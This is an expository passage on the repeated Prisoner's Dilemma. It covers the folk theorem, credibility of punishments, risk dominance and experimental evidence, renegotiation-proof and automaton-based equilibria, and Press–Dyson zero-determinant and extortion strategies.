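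On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the feasible payoffs form a four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (0, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 0). The payoffs that give each player at least 1 form a smaller figure with corners at (1, 1), (1, 4⅓), (3, 3) and (4⅓, 1). The theorem covers every point in this smaller figure where both players get more than 1. In this game, the points where a player gets exactly 1 are also equilibrium payoffs if the players are patient enough. All four corners are equilibrium payoffs when δ is at least 5/7, and the players can reach any point between them by letting a coin toss or similar event decide which of those equilibria to play. Much of the region gives the players unequal payoffs.

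The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma extends the grim-trigger argument. The players follow any pattern of moves that produces the target payoffs, and if either departs from it, both defect forever. A player who departs gains at most 2 points once, then loses, on average, the difference between their target payoff and the 1 point from mutual defection in each later round. If δ is close enough to 1, the loss outweighs the gain.

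The same method supports wasteful patterns. Two players could cooperate in odd rounds, defect in even rounds, and punish any departure with permanent defection. Each would average 2 a round in the long run. In a round meant for cooperation, a player scores (3 + δ)/(1 + δ) by cooperating and 5 − 4δ by defecting, so the pattern is an equilibrium when δ is at least about 0.71. It requires more patience than constant cooperation because players who cooperate only half the time lose less when cooperation ends.

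The history of the theorem is mostly about making the punishment credible. In the original version, the other players hold anyone who deviates down to their minimax value forever. This is enough for a Nash equilibrium, but in some games the punishment also hurts the punishers, who might prefer not to carry it out. James Friedman avoided the problem in 1971 by having players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game. This threat is credible because repeating a one-round equilibrium is itself an equilibrium, but in many games it is a milder punishment and so supports fewer outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman explicitly considered only Nash equilibrium, although his strategies are also subgame perfect.

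Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed that subgame-perfect equilibria can support the full range of payoffs in games without discounting. In their construction, the other players punish a deviator just long enough to cancel the gain, then punish anyone who failed to take part. If punishing hurts a player more than being punished, each further level of punishment must last longer than the one before. Discounting can make this impossible, because payoffs far in the future count for little. Fudenberg and Maskin solved the problem for two players by having both hold each other to their minimax values for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either breaks off the punishment early, it starts again. With three or more players the theorem needs an extra condition, which ensures that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

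Most of this machinery is unnecessary for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is both the equilibrium of the one-round game and the harshest punishment available. Friedman's simple threat therefore supports every payoff pair in the region.

Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, emphasises that the theorem identifies payoffs that can occur in equilibrium but does not predict which will occur. It also assumes sufficiently patient players, though they may not need extraordinary patience. Berg and Kärki (2018), in *Critical Discount Factor Values in Discounted Supergames*, calculated the lowest discount factor at which all feasible and individually rational payoffs are available in symmetric two-player, two-move games, and found that it is not very high in many of them.

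### Tit for tat's threat is usually not credible

Tit for tat can also sustain cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. If Bob uses it, his next move depends only on Ann's last one, so she needs to compare only three plans. Always cooperating gives her 3, always defecting gives her 5 − 4δ, and alternating between defection and cooperation gives her 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a score of 5/(1 + δ). Neither alternative beats always cooperating when δ is at least 2/3. With grim trigger, δ can be as low as 1/2, because a player who defects against it can't restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while the other defects.

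Suppose δ = 0.9, both players use tit for tat, and Bob defects once by mistake. Ann is supposed to defect in the next round while Bob cooperates, after which they keep swapping roles. She would score 5/1.9, or about 2.63. If she ignored the mistake and cooperated, Bob would cooperate too, and she would score 3. She would therefore prefer not to carry out her threat to retaliate, so this pair of strategies is not subgame perfect.

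*A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988) works out exactly when the pair is subgame perfect. Its argument relies on tit for tat ignoring its user's own past moves. If Ann cooperated in the last round, Bob's plan from now on is the same whether he cooperated or defected in that round. If she is making a best reply in both cases, she must therefore get the same score in both. But tit for tat gives her 3 after mutual cooperation and 5/(1 + δ) after Bob's defection, and these are equal only if δ = 2/3. If Ann defected in the last round, her score is 5δ/(1 + δ) if Bob cooperated and 1 if he defected, and these are equal only if δ = 1/4. No discount factor satisfies both conditions, so the pair is never subgame perfect with these payoffs.

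The conditions can agree for some other payoffs, but only if T + S = R + P and only at a single discount factor. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, that discount factor is 1/4. Kalai and colleagues also proved, more generally, that both players must defect in every round if at least one reacts only to the other's past moves and the pair of strategies remains subgame perfect when the other player's discount factor varies slightly.

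Grim trigger avoids this problem because it takes both players' moves into account. As memory-one strategies, grim trigger and tit for tat differ only in p3, the probability of cooperating after a round in which you defected and the other player cooperated. A grim-trigger player who has defected by mistake expects the other player to retaliate and keeps defecting, which is the best reply to retaliation.

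A pair of strategies that take both players' moves into account may still not be an equilibrium. Suppose two players use win-stay, lose-shift with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If one defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The defector gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points a round later, so defecting is profitable for any δ below 1 and the pair is not an equilibrium. Under the long-run average, the gain and loss cancel, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

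### Rationality alone no longer decides

Whether rational players must defect now depends on δ. If δ is below 1/5, always defecting is best against every opponent, by the same calculation that starts the induction in Becker and Cudd's argument.

When δ is above 1/5, defection is no longer dominant. Suppose Bob defects in the first round, then always cooperates if Ann cooperated in that round and always defects if she didn't. Ann scores 1 by defecting throughout. If she cooperates once and then defects forever, she gets 0 in the first round and 5 in every later one, for a score of 5δ, which is more than 1. But against an opponent who always defects, cooperating first lowers her score. No strategy can be best against both opponents, because the best first move differs.

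Once the discount factor exceeds 1/5, defection is no longer dominant, but every equilibrium still consists of mutual defection until the discount factor reaches 1/4. From 1/4 upwards, taking turns defecting is also an equilibrium, and from 1/2 so is constant cooperation.

Common knowledge of rationality might still rule out some of these strategies. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what that assumption implies when the players' expectations may be wrong. They called the remaining strategies "rationalizable". Each is a best reply to some belief about the opponent, where the opponent's expected strategy is itself a best reply to some belief, and so on without end.

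Any strategy that is a best reply to itself is rationalizable. Ann can use grim trigger because she expects Bob to use it, and she can expect that because she thinks he expects her to use it. The same reasoning supports always defect. When δ is at least 1/2, both strategies are rationalizable, and requiring subgame perfection rules out neither, since it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger or for both to always defect.

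Rational players may not even reach an equilibrium, because each may make a best reply to a wrong expectation about the other. If Ann expects Bob to play grim trigger and Bob expects Ann to always defect, she cooperates in the first round and he defects, and then both defect forever. Ann would have done better to defect from the start, and if δ is above 1/2, Bob would have done better to cooperate.

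## Do stricter standards of rationality single out defection?

Common knowledge of rationality doesn't settle the choice between grim trigger and always defect when δ is at least 1/2. Game theorists have therefore tried to narrow the choice by modeling players who are unsure which strategy their opponent will use, who can talk after a defection, or who dislike complicated strategies.

### Risk dominance

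John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988. If a symmetric game has two strategies and each is a best reply to itself, the risk-dominant strategy is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to use either. The two hunters who settled for hares in the stag hunt reasoned this way.

A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, so economists usually simplify the problem by comparing only grim trigger and always defect. Ann's discounted scores are:

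| | Bob uses grim trigger | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann uses grim trigger | 3 | δ |
| Ann always defects | 5 − 4δ | 1 |

The δ in the top row is her score for getting 0 in the first round and 1 in every later one. If she thinks Bob is equally likely to use either strategy, grim trigger is at least as good for her when

3 + δ ≥ (5 − 4δ) + 1, which means δ ≥ 3/5.

For other payoffs the threshold is (T + P − S − R)/(T − S). *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives it from axioms for choosing among equilibria. This threshold is always higher than the one at which constant cooperation becomes an equilibrium. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, risk dominance favours defection when δ is between 1/2 and 3/5, and cooperation when δ is higher.

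A patient player doesn't need to be very confident that the other will cooperate. Grim trigger is worth trying for Ann if the chance that Bob uses it too is at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This threshold is 100% at δ = 0.5, 50% at δ = 0.6, 20% at δ = 0.75 and about 6% at δ = 0.9. Ann risks losing 1 point once, but if Bob does use grim trigger, she gains 2 points in every round after the first.

The sucker's payoff, S, affects this calculation but has no effect on whether grim trigger is an equilibrium, because two players who use grim trigger never receive S. If S fell from 0 to −5, constant cooperation would still be an equilibrium from δ = 1/2, but it would be risk dominant only from δ = 4/5.

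The result could depend on which cooperative strategy is compared with always defect. Tit for tat gives the same threshold as grim trigger, since both play identically against a constant defector. Win-stay, lose-shift does much worse, because it goes back to cooperating with a constant defector every second round. With these payoffs it is never the safer choice, however patient the players are. Blonski and Spagnolo showed in 2001 that if any cooperative strategy passes this test against always defect, grim trigger does too, so the usual comparison with grim trigger is as favorable to cooperation as possible.

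Breitmoser (2013) interprets the same threshold differently in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*. Above it, the game has an equilibrium in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random after their moves differed. At δ = 3/5, for example, Bob can open with cooperation and then use (1, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Ann then scores 3 whatever she does, so she can do no better than use the same strategy. Breitmoser shows that equilibria of this type survive small changes in the payoffs and small errors in what players observe.

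### What people do when the end is random

To create a game without a known last round, experimenters have a computer decide at random after each round whether to continue. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran six versions with 266 undergraduates at New York University. In every version, a player earned 50 points for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection, and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The versions differed in the points for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) and the chance of another round (1/2 or 3/4). Each student played a single version between 23 and 77 times, with a new randomly chosen partner each time.

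In the table, "trust needed" is how likely the other player must be to play grim trigger for grim trigger to do as well as always defect. Embrey and colleagues used this measure. Cooperation is risk dominant when it is below 0.5.

| Mutual cooperation pays | Chance of another round | Trust needed | Cooperated in round 1, first game | Cooperated in round 1, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | Not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
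| 40 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

Players' choices bore little relation to the theory at first but followed it much more closely with experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared games that began in a student's first ten rounds of play with games that began after 110 rounds. Cooperation in the first round of a game fell from 29% to 5.5% where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and from 31% to 22% where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. It rose from 47% to 71% where it was risk dominant.

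Even so, risk dominance didn't guarantee cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette ran nine sessions in which cooperation was risk dominant, and in three of them fewer students cooperated in the last game than in the first. Only the version in the bottom row of the table reached high cooperation in every session.

The pattern holds across a larger body of experiments. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. By the seventh game, 56% of subjects cooperated in the first round when cooperation was risk dominant and 16% when it wasn't. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it was about as rare as in one-round games. Where it was risk dominant, cooperation among experienced players rose as the trust it required fell. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from experiments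 that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had helped run, but the main results also held in other researchers' data.

One experiment in the survey shows how much the sucker's payoff matters. Blonski and colleagues had 20 subjects play a game with a 3/4 chance of another round and payoffs equivalent to 5, 3, 1 and −15. Constant cooperation is an equilibrium in this game, as it would be with S = 0, but it isn't risk dominant, and the subjects cooperated very little.

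Luck also affected what people learned. According to the survey, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. They were also 6 points more likely to open with cooperation after a 15-round game than after a 5-round one, even though the chance of continuing was the same. Groups playing the same game can therefore move towards different equilibria, depending on whom their members meet early.

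Earlier evidence supports the theoretical distinction between known and unknown endings. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with fixed-length games of the same expected length, and found more cooperation when the end was random. With δ = 1/2, one set of payoffs allowed constant cooperation in equilibrium and another allowed only turn-taking. Subjects cooperated with each other more often under the first set, and there was some evidence of turn-taking under the second.

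But doubt about the other player can't explain everything people do in these games. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed that doubt by having subjects play against a computer and telling them it used grim trigger. More subjects than predicted cooperated in the first round. Some defected later, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon, and others tried to cooperate after defecting, which is pointless against grim trigger. A later version (Duffy et al., 2026) reports that only 1–3% of subjects made the rational choice every time, and 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. Some of the defection that looks like caution in other experiments may therefore be error.

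### Would players carry out a punishment that hurts both?

If Ann and Bob both play grim trigger and Ann defects once, they each earn 1 a round from then on, although both could earn 3. If they can talk, Ann might ask Bob to overlook her defection this once, and Bob would gain by agreeing. But if Ann can count on his forgiveness, the threat of permanent defection no longer deters her. The economist Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that constant defection was the only outcome of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that could survive this kind of renegotiation.

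van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, refuted the conjecture by finding punishments that benefit the player who carries them out. Suppose Ann and Bob normally cooperate. If Ann defects, she must cooperate in the next round while Bob defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If she refuses and defects again, she owes the same penance in the following round. The same rule applies to Bob.

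If Ann defects, she gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round, when she gets 0 instead of 3. She doesn't benefit overall if 3δ ≥ 2, that is, if δ ≥ 2/3.

She must also be willing to do the penance. If she accepts it, she gets 0 now and 3 in every later round, for a score of 3δ. If she puts it off for a round, she gets 1 now, 0 in the next round, and 3 in every round after that, for a score of (1 − δ) + 3δ². Accepting is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/3.

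Bob gets 5 during Ann's penance and 3 afterwards, for a score of 5 − 2δ, so he would refuse an offer to skip the penance. With δ = 0.9, he scores 3.2 by insisting on it and 3 by forgiving her. Ann scores 2.7 if she does the penance.

A single round of penance is too mild when δ is below 2/3, but the players can make it last longer. At δ = 1/2, they could toss a coin after each round of penance, returning to cooperation on heads and repeating the penance on tails. This lowers Ann's score to 1, which is just enough to deter her, and raises Bob's to 4⅓. Farrell and Maskin (1989) report in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that van Damme showed cooperation can survive renegotiation at exactly the discount factors at which it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

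Like grim trigger, the penance rule cooperates once against a constant defector and then defects forever, because the opponent never does the penance. It therefore has the same risk-dominance threshold, δ = 3/5, but it avoids grim trigger's problem that both players would like to call off the punishment.

Farrell and Maskin (1989) define two standards in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Under the first, a subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation it can lead to is worse for both players than another it can lead to. Grim trigger fails because it can lead to constant cooperation or to constant defection, which is worse for both players. Always defect passes because it leads to the same future after every history, so the players have nothing better to switch to within that equilibrium.

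The weak standard excludes some patterns of play but very few payoffs. For example, it excludes the wasteful equilibrium in which players cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, because before each even round both would prefer to skip to the next odd one. But Farrell and Maskin prove that patient players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can still reach every feasible payoff pair that gives both more than P. The proof works because Bob can hold Ann to at most P by defecting, and he earns T if she cooperates meanwhile. The result doesn't extend to every game. When two firms compete on price, for instance, an efficient split of the profits meets the standard only if neither firm gets much less than a third.

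An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and never leaves the players in a situation where both would prefer another equilibrium that passes the weak test. Constant defection is not strongly renegotiation-proof when players are patient, because both would rather switch to cooperation backed by penance. The remaining payoffs are the efficient ones that give each player more than P. These payoffs can be unequal. For example, an equilibrium in which Ann averages just over 1 and Bob nearly 4⅓ can be strongly renegotiation-proof.

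Farrell and Maskin think the strong standard may be too strict. It can reject an equilibrium because the players would prefer another one, even if that one isn't credible either, and in some games no equilibrium meets it. They also consider a more extreme view, that past moves are over and shouldn't affect what players do next. That would rule out every threat and leave only defection. They reject this view because it probably understates how much history affects behaviour in repeated games. It would also prevent Bob from imposing a penance that benefits him.

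### The cost of a complicated strategy

In 1986 the economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed treating strategies as simple machines. A machine has a finite number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Always defect needs one state, while grim trigger and tit for tat need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) studied players who care about both their payoffs and the number of states they use. In the version most relevant here, players care first about their long-run average payoff and use the number of states only to break ties.

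Even this slight preference for simplicity undermines grim trigger. When both players use it, they cooperate forever and never enter the defecting state. Ann could drop that state, always cooperate, and still average 3. But if she always cooperates, Bob's best reply is to always defect. Tit for tat has the same problem. In equilibrium, a machine can't have a punishment state that it never uses.

Cooperation is still possible if the players use their punishment states at the start. One three-state machine defects in rounds one and two and then cooperates, but starts over whenever the opponent departs from this sequence. Two such machines each earn 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and so on, for a long-run average of 3. A player who always defects against it earns 1, 1, 5 repeatedly, for an average of 7/3. No machine with fewer than three states can average 3 against it, because a player has to count the two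 opening defections to know when to start cooperating. Two of these machines are therefore in equilibrium, but so are two players who always defect.

Theorists have turned to evolutionary stability to choose between these equilibria. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population using it can resist any small group of newcomers, or mutants, using another strategy. Mutants fail if they do worse against the population's members than those members do against each other. If they do equally well, they fail only if they do worse against each other than the population's members do against them.

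Two versions of this idea lead to opposite results. Suppose almost everyone always defects, but a small share ε of the population uses grim trigger. The defectors average 1 against everyone. The grim-trigger players average 3 against each other and 1 against defectors, because the loss in the first round doesn't affect a long-run average. They therefore average 1 + 2ε overall, but grim trigger uses one more state than always defecting.

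In *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (1992), Binmore and Samuelson compared average payoffs across the whole population first and counted states only to break ties. Under this rule, the grim-trigger players' advantage of 2ε makes a population of defectors unstable, however small ε is. More generally, they found that only outcomes with the highest possible total payoff are stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means cooperation in almost every round.

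*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) instead included complexity in the value of each meeting and weighted the meetings by how often they occur. Nearly all of a grim-trigger player's meetings are with defectors, where its extra state brings no benefit. If ε is small enough, the small but frequent loss from complexity outweighs the rare gain from meeting another grim-trigger player, and the defectors resist the invasion. Volij proved that always defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy under these assumptions.

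If an extra state lowers a strategy's payoff by a fixed c points per round, grim trigger invades when 2ε is greater than c. In effect, Binmore and Samuelson let c shrink to zero first, so even a tiny group of mutants gains enough to offset it, whereas Volij lets the group of mutants shrink first, so even a tiny c stops them.

Volij also has to show that no cooperative machine is stable. Suppose everyone uses the three-state machine above. A mutant could make the same moves, defecting twice and then cooperating forever, but ignore what the opponent does. It also needs three states, and it does equally well against the original machines and against other mutants, so it can spread. Always defect can then exploit the mutants almost every round. The same argument applies to any machine with more than one state that is a best reply to itself.

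Volij objects that Binmore and Samuelson's players have inconsistent preferences. The players prefer grim trigger if there is any chance, however small, of meeting another grim-trigger player, but prefer always defect if that chance is zero. This jump violates one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Someone who uses complexity only to break ties could accept the jump, however, since that person would not give up any payoff to use fewer states. The result therefore depends on whether players would give up some payoff for a simpler strategy or use complexity only to break ties.

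Other assumptions also affect which payoffs are stable. In 1996 David Cooper used a weaker standard, neutral stability, which requires only that mutants do no better than the rest of the population. With small positive complexity costs, both players can then receive almost any equal payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. In 1990 Fudenberg and Maskin had let players occasionally make mistakes and found that, under particular assumptions about what players believe about those mistakes, only the cooperative payoff is stable.

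Volij also studied a population that learns. In each period, every player looks at a sample of recent choices and adopts a best reply, choosing at random if there are several. If the number of states a machine can have is limited, everyone is certain to end up always defecting, though the proof doesn't show how long this takes. The players may cooperate for a while, but eventually they happen to adopt machines that ignore the opponent, and defectors take over. After that nobody has a reason to change, because always defecting is the only best reply to itself.

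Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded from their 2011 experimental data that people don't always settle on defection, or always on cooperation. People also seem willing to keep punishments they rarely use. In a 2015 experiment described in the survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects for complete plans, which reveal threats that would never show up in their moves. In a version with a 3/4 chance of another round and payoffs favourable to cooperation, 35% chose grim trigger and 30% chose tit for tat, while only 8% chose to always cooperate.

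## How does an extortion strategy work?

Grim trigger and the penance rule keep Bob cooperating by deterring him from defecting. With an extortion strategy, Ann instead picks four probabilities and sticks to them, which forces the two players' long-run average payoffs onto a line she chooses, whatever Bob does. This works because there is a limit on how often a player can change moves.

### Ann's switches have to balance

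Ann must switch back to cooperation before she can switch to defection again, so the number of switches in each direction can differ by at most one. Over endless play, the two kinds of switch must therefore happen at the same rate.

Let v1, v2, v3 and v4 be the long-run shares of rounds that end in cc, cd, dc and dd, with Ann's move first. After cc she switches to defection with probability 1 − p1, and after cd with probability 1 − p2. After dc she switches to cooperation with probability p3, and after dd with probability p4. The two rates are equal when

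v1(p1 − 1) + v2(p2 − 1) + v3p3 + v4p4 = 0.

Akin credits this equation and its short proof to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. If v1 to v4 are the probabilities of the four outcomes in a single round, the left side is the change in Ann's probability of cooperating from that round to the next. Over n rounds, these changes add up to the difference between her last probability and her first, which is at most 1 in size. The average change is this difference divided by n, so it shrinks to zero as n grows.

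The proof works for any strategy Bob uses, so the equation holds even if he remembers the whole game, chooses at random or changes his plan every round.

For grim trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0), the equation reduces to v2 = 0, so Bob can't keep exploiting Ann. For tit for tat, (1, 0, 1, 0), it becomes v2 = v3. The players then exploit each other equally often, so their long-run average payoffs are equal.

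### From four probabilities to a line

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann's average A and Bob's average B are

A = 3v1 + 5v3 + v4

B = 3v1 + 5v2 + v4.

Suppose Ann chooses three numbers α, β and γ and sets her probabilities so that

p1 − 1 = 3α + 3β + γ

p2 − 1 = 5β + γ

p3 = 5α + γ

p4 = α + β + γ.

Each right-hand side is α times Ann's payoff in that outcome, plus β times Bob's, plus γ. Because the four shares add up to 1, the balance equation turns into

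αA + βB + γ = 0.

This is a line on the graph of the two players' averages. Bob can affect where on the line they end up, but he can't move them off it.

Ann can't force every line, because her four probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1. Most memory-one strategies don't force a line at all, because all four probabilities would have to be set using only three numbers. A general condition given by Akin implies that, with these payoffs, a strategy can force such a line only if 2(p2 + p3) = 3p1 + p4 − 1. Tit for tat meets this condition, but grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift don't.

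A player who ignores history also forces the two payoffs onto a line. If Ann always defects, for example, Bob's payoff falls a quarter of a point below 1 for every point that hers rises above 1. Theorists usually reserve the name "zero-determinant" for strategies that satisfy the equations above and treat these unconditional strategies separately. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) proves that no memory-one strategy outside these two groups forces such a line when players discount the future.

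### How Press and Dyson found it

William Press recalls in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012) that he was studying a different question, whether any pair of memory-one strategies was evolutionarily stable, and wrote a program to search for such a pair. The program assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, and it kept crashing at points where this was false. Those points all lay on a plane. Press showed the problem to Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later.

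Press and Dyson treat play between two memory-one strategies as a Markov chain, in which the last outcome fixes the probabilities of the next. They showed that any weighted sum of the long-run shares of the four outcomes is proportional to the determinant of a four-by-four matrix. One column of the matrix depends only on Ann's strategy, another only on Bob's, and the last contains the weights. A determinant is zero when two columns match, so Ann can make αA + βB + γ equal zero by matching her column to the weights, whatever Bob's column contains. The name "zero-determinant" comes from this step.

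The formula doesn't cover every case, because it divides by a second determinant that can also be zero. Kevin O'Bryant pointed this out in a comment on *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012), and the mathematician Mike Shulman replied that it happens, for instance, when both players use tit for tat. The balance equation doesn't involve this division, so it covers these cases too.

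### Building an extortion strategy

Ann wants her surplus over the mutual-defection payoff to be χ times Bob's:

A − 1 = χ(B − 1).

To get this line, she calculates how far each outcome departs from the ratio she wants, then multiplies the result by a positive number φ, which she can choose within limits.

| Last round | Ann's surplus | Bob's surplus | Ann's surplus − χ × Bob's | Ann's probability of cooperating next |
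|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2χ | p1 = 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) |
| cd | −1 | 4 | −1 − 4χ | p2 = 1 − φ(4χ + 1) |
| dc | 4 | −1 | 4 + χ | p3 = φ(χ + 4) |
| dd | 0 | 0 | 0 | p4 = 0 |

The fourth column tracks whether Ann is ahead of or behind her target ratio. After she exploits Bob, she is ahead and sometimes returns to cooperation. After Bob exploits her, she is far behind and often defects. When χ is above 1, mutual cooperation also leaves her behind because it gives both players the same surplus, so she sometimes defects after Bob has cooperated with her.

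Mutual defection adds nothing to the account, so p4, the probability that Ann cooperates after it, must be 0. If p4 were positive, Bob could defect in every round and average more than 1 while Ann averaged less than 1.

The limits on φ come from keeping the probabilities between 0 and 1. Of the four, p2 reaches its limit first, which gives

0 < φ ≤ 1/(4χ + 1).

If φ were 0, the strategy would be (1, 1, 0, 0). Ann would repeat her opening move forever, and the balance equation would not restrict the scores.

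Press said that φ was harder to interpret than χ. Changing φ doesn't affect the line, but each of Ann's chances of switching moves is proportional to φ, so halving it makes her switch half as often in any given situation. Halving φ also makes the expected averages take longer to approach the line. By the argument that proves the balance equation, the expected averages over n rounds put (A − 1) − χ(B − 1) within 1/(φn) of zero, its value on the line.

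### An extortion factor of three

With χ = 3, φ can be at most 1/13. Press and Dyson take the midpoint, φ = 1/26, which gives the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

Suppose Bob always cooperates. The only outcomes are then cc and dc. Ann leaves cooperation with probability 4/26 and returns to it with probability 7/26, so her switches balance when 4v1 = 7v3. This means that 7/11 of the rounds are mutual cooperation and Ann exploits Bob in the other 4/11. The averages are

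A = 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73

B = 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91.

Ann's surplus is 30/11 and Bob's is 10/11, a ratio of exactly three. The ratio is the same against other opponents, though the scores are not:

| Bob's strategy | Ann's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Toss a coin every round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
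| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Tit for tat forces the players' average payoffs to be equal, and the only point on Ann's line with equal averages is 1 each. One of Ann's unprovoked defections eventually leads to a round of mutual defection, after which both players always defect.

After 100 rounds, the expected averages are off target by at most 0.26, and after 1,000 rounds by at most 0.026. Actual scores also vary by chance, so Bob would need a long record to recognise the ratio from the scores alone.

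If Bob always cooperates, Ann earns more with a higher extortion factor χ, but each increase adds less. At χ = 2 she averages 3.5 and Bob averages 2.25. At χ = 10 they average about 4.13 and 1.31. As χ grows without limit, their averages approach 4⅓ and 1, which is also a corner of the region of equilibrium payoffs in the folk theorem. At that corner Bob does no better than he would by always defecting, so, as Press and Dyson note, he has no reason to cooperate.

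### Setting the other player's score

Ann can also choose a line that fixes Bob's average at some number K and leaves her own free. The same method gives

(1 − φ(3 − K), 1 − φ(5 − K), φK, φ(K − 1)).

With K = 2 and φ = 1/4, the strategy is (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Bob always defects against it, Ann cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, so he gets 5 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, which averages 2. If he always cooperates, he gets 3 in two-thirds of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which also averages 2.

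Ann averages 0.75 in the first case and 3.67 in the second. She completely controls Bob's score, but her own depends heavily on how he plays.

Ann can choose any K from 1 to 3. A higher K would make p1 greater than 1, and a lower K would make p4 negative. Shulman explains these limits without algebra. Bob can get at least 1 by always defecting, so Ann can't hold him below that. If he always cooperates, he can't get more than 3, so she can't guarantee him more than that.

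By the same kind of argument, Ann can't fix her own score. She can't average more than 1 if Bob always defects, or less than 3 if he always cooperates, so no single score is possible in both cases. The equations have only one solution here, the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), which doesn't fix her score.

In their comments on the 2012 paper, Sigmund and Nowak said they had already known about strategies that fix the opponent's payoff, but not about the much larger family that links the two players' scores. Press and Dyson suggested that Ann could use score-setting to reward whatever she wanted from Bob, such as an arbitrary pattern in his last 1,000 moves, by changing K from time to time. If Bob only followed his own score, he would learn to produce the pattern.

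If both players know about these strategies, each could set the other's score to 3. Neither could then raise their own average by changing strategy, because the other player controls that average. Press describes this as a treaty in which a player whose score drops may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the stability of such an agreement depends on whether the players can credibly threaten to retaliate.

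### Tit for tat and generous strategies

Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 in the extortion formulas gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit for tat. Smaller values of φ give slower versions that also force equal scores. At φ = 1/10, for example, the strategy is (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0), so Ann copies Bob's last move half the time and repeats her own last move the other half. Press and Dyson observe that anyone who knew only tit for tat might have thought that a strategy linking the two scores had to be fair.

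The line can also pass through the point where both players average 3. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin drew attention to this variant in a commentary published with the original paper. For example, (1, 9/16, 1/2, 1/8) makes Ann's shortfall from 3 twice as large as Bob's. If Bob always cooperates, both average 3. Theorists call these strategies generous.

| Ann's strategy | What it forces |
|---|---|
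| Tit for tat: (1, 0, 1, 0) | A = B |
| Extortion: (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | A − 1 = 3(B − 1) |
| Score-setting: (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | B = 2 |
| Generous: (1, 9/16, 1/2, 1/8) | 3 − A = 2(3 − B) |

### Does a longer memory help Bob?

Press and Dyson proved that against a fixed memory-one strategy, which remembers only the last round, an opponent who studies the last thousand rounds can't do any better than one with a short memory.

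Suppose Bob follows a complicated plan and, over the whole game, cooperates after 70% of the rounds of mutual cooperation and after some other percentage of each of the other three outcomes. A simpler player who remembers only the last round and cooperates at random with those same probabilities would produce the same long-run shares of the four outcomes, and therefore the same average payoffs for both players. This is because Ann's next move depends only on the last outcome, so the patterns that the simpler player leaves out don't affect how she responds.

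The game theorist Drew Fudenberg told Press and Dyson that this was not very surprising. One round has no physical effect on the next, so a player has reason to take the past into account only if the opponent does. If Ann looks back only one round, Bob doesn't need to look back further.

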